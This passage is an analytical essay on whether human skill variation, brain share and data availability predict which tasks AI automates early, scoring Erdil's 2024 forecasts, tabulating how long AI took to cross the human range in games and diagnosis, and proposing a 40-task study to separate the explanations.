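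People may differ for a similar reason, known as mutational load. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and selection removes some of the old ones. To use invented numbers, suppose that each child has one new mutation that slightly impairs thinking, and that selection removes 1% of the existing ones per generation. The average number per person would grow until it reached 100, when removals would equal arrivals. If selection removed 5%, the average would settle at 20. People would vary in either case, because some inherit more of these mutations than others.

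The example supports Erdil's claim that stronger selection leaves fewer mutations and therefore less variation, but not the step from wide variation to early automation. People with 80 and 120 harmful mutations have brains of the same design, and an engineer has to create that design. A skill that depends on more genes also gives mutations more ways to damage it. If such skills are harder to engineer too, a wide human range could indicate that automation will come late.

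### Scoring the forecasts of December 2024

Erdil used this reasoning, together with the availability of data, to predict which tasks AI would partly or fully automate before others. Nearly two years later, the record looks like this:

| Work | Forecast | Evidence to October 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and research | Early | Models solve difficult set problems and complete many research tasks that take hours, but wrote poor papers on open questions | Partly right |
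| Software | Early | The length of tasks that agents complete has grown from about an hour to as much as a working week | Right so far |
| Writing, music and digital art | Early | An older survey already rated programs above people at still images, with human guidance | Weak test |
| High-level management | Large productivity gains | No comparable measurements | Open |
| Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Late | Robot models still struggle with varied objects | Right so far |

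In research, agents have done much better at tasks that someone had already defined than at judging which ideas were worth pursuing.

Driverless taxis already crash less often than human drivers in most of the cities where researchers have compared them. This fits poorly with Erdil's forecast that any job with heavy demands on perception and movement would resist automation, but driving needs much less dexterity than plumbing or surgery.

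Most of these results don't test the variation signal separately, because data alone would have led to similar forecasts. Comparing software with management is more informative. Erdil thinks the gap between typical and exceptional people is larger in management, so variation alone would put management first. Data would put software first, because huge amounts of code have been published but few records of managers' decisions have. Software is clearly ahead in what researchers have measured. This fits Erdil's full forecast better than it fits the variation signal, because he had expected a shortage of data, along with legal and social obstacles, to hold management back.

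Nobody has applied the signal as he stated it, either. That would require comparing median and exceptional people who have had equal training, but the people in the examples above had very different amounts of training.

### Time spent within the human range

Another way to measure the range of human ability is by how long machines took to cross it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. On this view, a machine that reached ordinary human ability would soon surpass everyone.

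In most games, AI took decades to cross the human performance range. The figures for Go and English draughts come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) and a companion page (Grace, 2020). Korzekwa (2020) covers the video game StarCraft, and the survey of five tasks covers poker.

| Task | Range crossed | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best person | 1957–2006 | 49 |
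| English draughts | Beginner to about the best person | 1956–1994 | 38 |
| Go | Beginner to the best person | before 1987–2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to strong professional | 1998–2018 | about 20 |
| Limit hold 'em poker | Above average to unbeatable | 1997–2015 | 18 |
| Retinal diagnosis | Just below expert to expert | 1996–2016 | 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained to trained person | | 3 |

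The early dates are uncertain. The rating of 800 for a chess program in 1957 comes from a diagram by Moravec that gives no source, and early Go programs seldom played in rated tournaments. The end date for chess is 2006 because Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 didn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. In 2006, the engine Rybka was rated 2902, and the human record at the time was 2851.

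Some of the end dates put machines ahead of the best humans earlier than the evidence supports. The draughts program Chinook won its 1994 title after six draws, when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, beat a strong professional in 2018. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reports that a later version could defeat 99.8% of players, which doesn't establish that it was better than the best players.

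The figures for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, are the least clear. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says the crossing took about ten years, although the dates it gives are twenty years apart. The 1996 program already found a larger share of cases than specialists did (88.4% compared with 82%), but it correctly cleared a smaller share of healthy eyes (83.5% compared with 95%). Later products don't all reach expert level. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on 311,604 images, in which the share of cases found ranged from 51% to 86% and most algorithms did no better than human graders.

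The long time AI takes to cross the human range counts against Yudkowsky's picture, at least for games. Alexander considers several explanations, including Grace's mutational load and his own suggestion that people have to play chess with brains that evolved for other purposes. He also suggests that machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their overall performance falls within the human range, but he finds it surprising that this would happen so often.

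His last suggestion is that the human range really is enormous. People may be so far beyond other animals that someone can be much less able than Einstein and still much more able than a chimpanzee. He uses the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size, as a rough guide. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from chimpanzees to people is larger than the step from mice to chimpanzees as a difference but smaller as a ratio, so these figures don't show whether the suggestion is right.

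The time programs take to cross the human range also depends on how quickly engineers improve them. By the estimate above, a modern engine needs about 300 times as much compute to play like a champion as to play like a beginner, or just over eight doublings. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, a fixed modern engine would cross the range in under 17 years. Chess programs took 49 years because their developers started with much worse software. The human range in chess therefore looks narrower in compute than in years.

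AI systems crossed the human range on ImageNet in three years, but this is at most weak evidence for Erdil's view that people vary little at evolutionarily old skills such as vision. That range covered only the gap between untrained and trained people, and developers were rapidly adding compute and data at the time.

### Brain share

If compute were the main limit, people should do relatively well at tasks that use a lot of the brain. Vision fits this prediction. Zheng and Meister describe the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what we see, as about 10,000 modules of 100,000 neurons each, or a billion neurons. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* gives about 86 billion neurons for the whole brain and 11.5 to 16 billion for the cortex. The primary visual cortex therefore has about 1% of the brain's neurons and 6–9% of the cortex's.

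Devoting a large share of the brain to a task evidently doesn't guarantee fast performance. Scientific American notes that the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control decisions, has billions of neurons, yet people make decisions very slowly.

Even a strong link between share and performance would be hard to interpret. If a skill matters for survival, evolution may both give it more of the brain and improve its methods. Tasks with a large s would then also have a high e, and we couldn't tell from the correlation alone which one mattered.

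### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second. To measure this, they count how many different outcomes a person could choose among and ignore variations that don't affect the task. A fast typist produces two words a second, with about five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

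2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Performance in memory contests can also be measured in bits per second. A deck of 52 cards has about 2^226 possible orders, so memorising one means storing about 226 bits. The record-holder in 2018 looked at the deck for 12.74 seconds, which is a rate of 17.7 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response in a laboratory | about 5 |
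| Playing Tetris | about 7 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising cards | 17.7 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* independently measured a similar rate of about 5 to 6 bits per second for pointing with a computer mouse.

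The senses take in far more information than a person's behaviour conveys. The colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit about a billion bits per second, 100 million times the typical rate of behaviour. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, about as much as a person's behaviour typically does. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, it performs 1e14 FLOP for every bit that affects what a person does.

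Critics object that the measure leaves out the control of movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, but he accepts the estimate for conscious tasks. Jiang makes a similar point about solving a Rubik's cube. The measure counts the solver's choices of moves, made only a few times per second, but not the precise control of many muscles that each turn requires.

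Paradromics, a brain-implant company, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, using 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. The company has an interest in showing that people could use a faster connection. It also treats every combination of positions as equally likely. Joints move together in predictable ways, so the true rate for this description is lower, just as the rate for typing is lower than the number of keys would suggest.

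Even if the measure covers only deliberate choices, it helps explain why people are bad at arithmetic and at searching through chess moves. Zheng and Meister argue that the brain processes sensory input in parallel but handles deliberate thought one item at a time. The visual cortex processes thousands of image patches at once, while a grandmaster considers one line of moves after another. More neurons wouldn't help much with a task the brain can only do in sequence.

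They reject the idea that neurons are too noisy, because single neurons can signal with a precision of about a millisecond. They prefer an evolutionary explanation, in which early nervous systems steered animals towards food and an animal could take only one path at a time. Human thought may have inherited this restriction. If so, the brain has plenty of compute for deliberate tasks but its architecture can't apply it, which counts as low algorithmic efficiency. No one has yet found the circuits that impose the limit.

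The narrow range of rates is also a problem for the variation signal. Typing, Tetris and memorising cards are all recent activities, but even champions at them stay within a factor of about two of 10 bits per second. People can therefore differ widely in results, as in the Putnam competition, while differing little in speed, so how they use each bit must matter more than their speed.

### Practice, contests and data

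Nearly everyone spends thousands of hours seeing, walking and talking, while few people spend that long on chess. Universal practice alone could make people perform similarly at evolutionarily old skills, even if evolution had not reduced the differences between them. Reading supports this alternative, because it is a recent skill, yet most adults in literate countries read fluently.

The available comparisons are also a biased sample of tasks. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that nobody holds contests between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. People arrange contests when both sides have a chance of winning, so the machines in them tend to perform within the human range, which may explain the coincidence that puzzled Alexander.

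Organisers can also change the rules to keep a contest close. Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar's results depended on how quickly it was allowed to give commands. The game mainly tests strategy unless the limit is loose enough for speed of control to matter too.

Data availability is the hardest of these problems to remove. Skills that leave records, such as programming, writing and board games, are mostly recent human inventions, so evolution has done little to improve the skills for which developers have the most training data. If machines do well at these skills, the reason could be either the abundant data or the short evolutionary history. Naming objects in photographs is a useful test case because it combines an old skill with abundant data, and machines learned it fairly early.

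### A study to separate the explanations

A better study would choose its tasks before looking at how well machines do them, and would include combinations that are rare in existing comparisons:

| | Plenty of training data | Little training data |
|---|---|---|
| Old skill | Naming objects, recognising voices | Judging ripeness by touch, crossing rubble |
| Recent skill | Programming, chess | A newly invented board game, an unfamiliar script |

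Researchers would choose ten tasks from each of the four groups, for a total of 40. For each task, they would randomly assign volunteers to different amounts of practice and record the median and best scores. They would then run the best available program with smaller and smaller compute budgets to find how much compute it needs to match the median person.

They would also need estimates of the share of the brain involved, perhaps from brain scans, and of the amount of training data that exists. Evolutionary biologists who haven't seen the results could rate how old each skill is and how much it has mattered for survival. The analysis would fit

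log(M/T) = k + a log s + b E + c log D + d log h,

where M/T is the matching compute per second of human effort, s is the share of the brain, E is the rating of evolutionary pressure, D is the amount of data and h is the volunteers' hours of practice, including earlier experience. The brain's total compute affects only the constant k. An error in it would leave the other estimates unchanged.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
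|---|---|
| *a* near 1 and *b* near 0 | Compute: people do best where they use more of the brain |
| *b* clearly positive | Efficiency that evolution produced |
| *d* clearly positive | Efficiency that comes from practice |
| *c* clearly negative and *b* near 0 | Data: machines do well where records are plentiful |
| All four near 0, with wide differences between tasks | Efficiency that differs for some other reason |

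How precisely b can be estimated depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Suppose the four factors leave differences of about two orders of magnitude unexplained. If evolutionary pressure and data were uncorrelated across the 40 tasks, the standard error of b would be about 0.3 orders of magnitude per standard deviation of pressure. If their correlation were −0.9, which is plausible for a list of famous AI achievements, the standard error would be about 0.7, and the study could easily miss an effect of one order of magnitude.

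On some tasks, no program will match the median person at any budget. These tasks must stay in the analysis as lower limits on M, because excluding them would remove the tasks where people have the greatest advantage.

The same data would test Erdil's variation signal. Researchers could measure the gap between the median and best people in doublings of machine compute, as in the chess example, and add it to the equation. If Erdil is right, a wider gap should go with a lower M/T, while Grace's argument gives no reason to expect this. Researchers should measure the gap with a different program from the one used for M. Otherwise, underestimating the compute needed to match the median person would both lower M/T and widen the measured gap, so the data would seem to support Erdil even if the signal were worthless.
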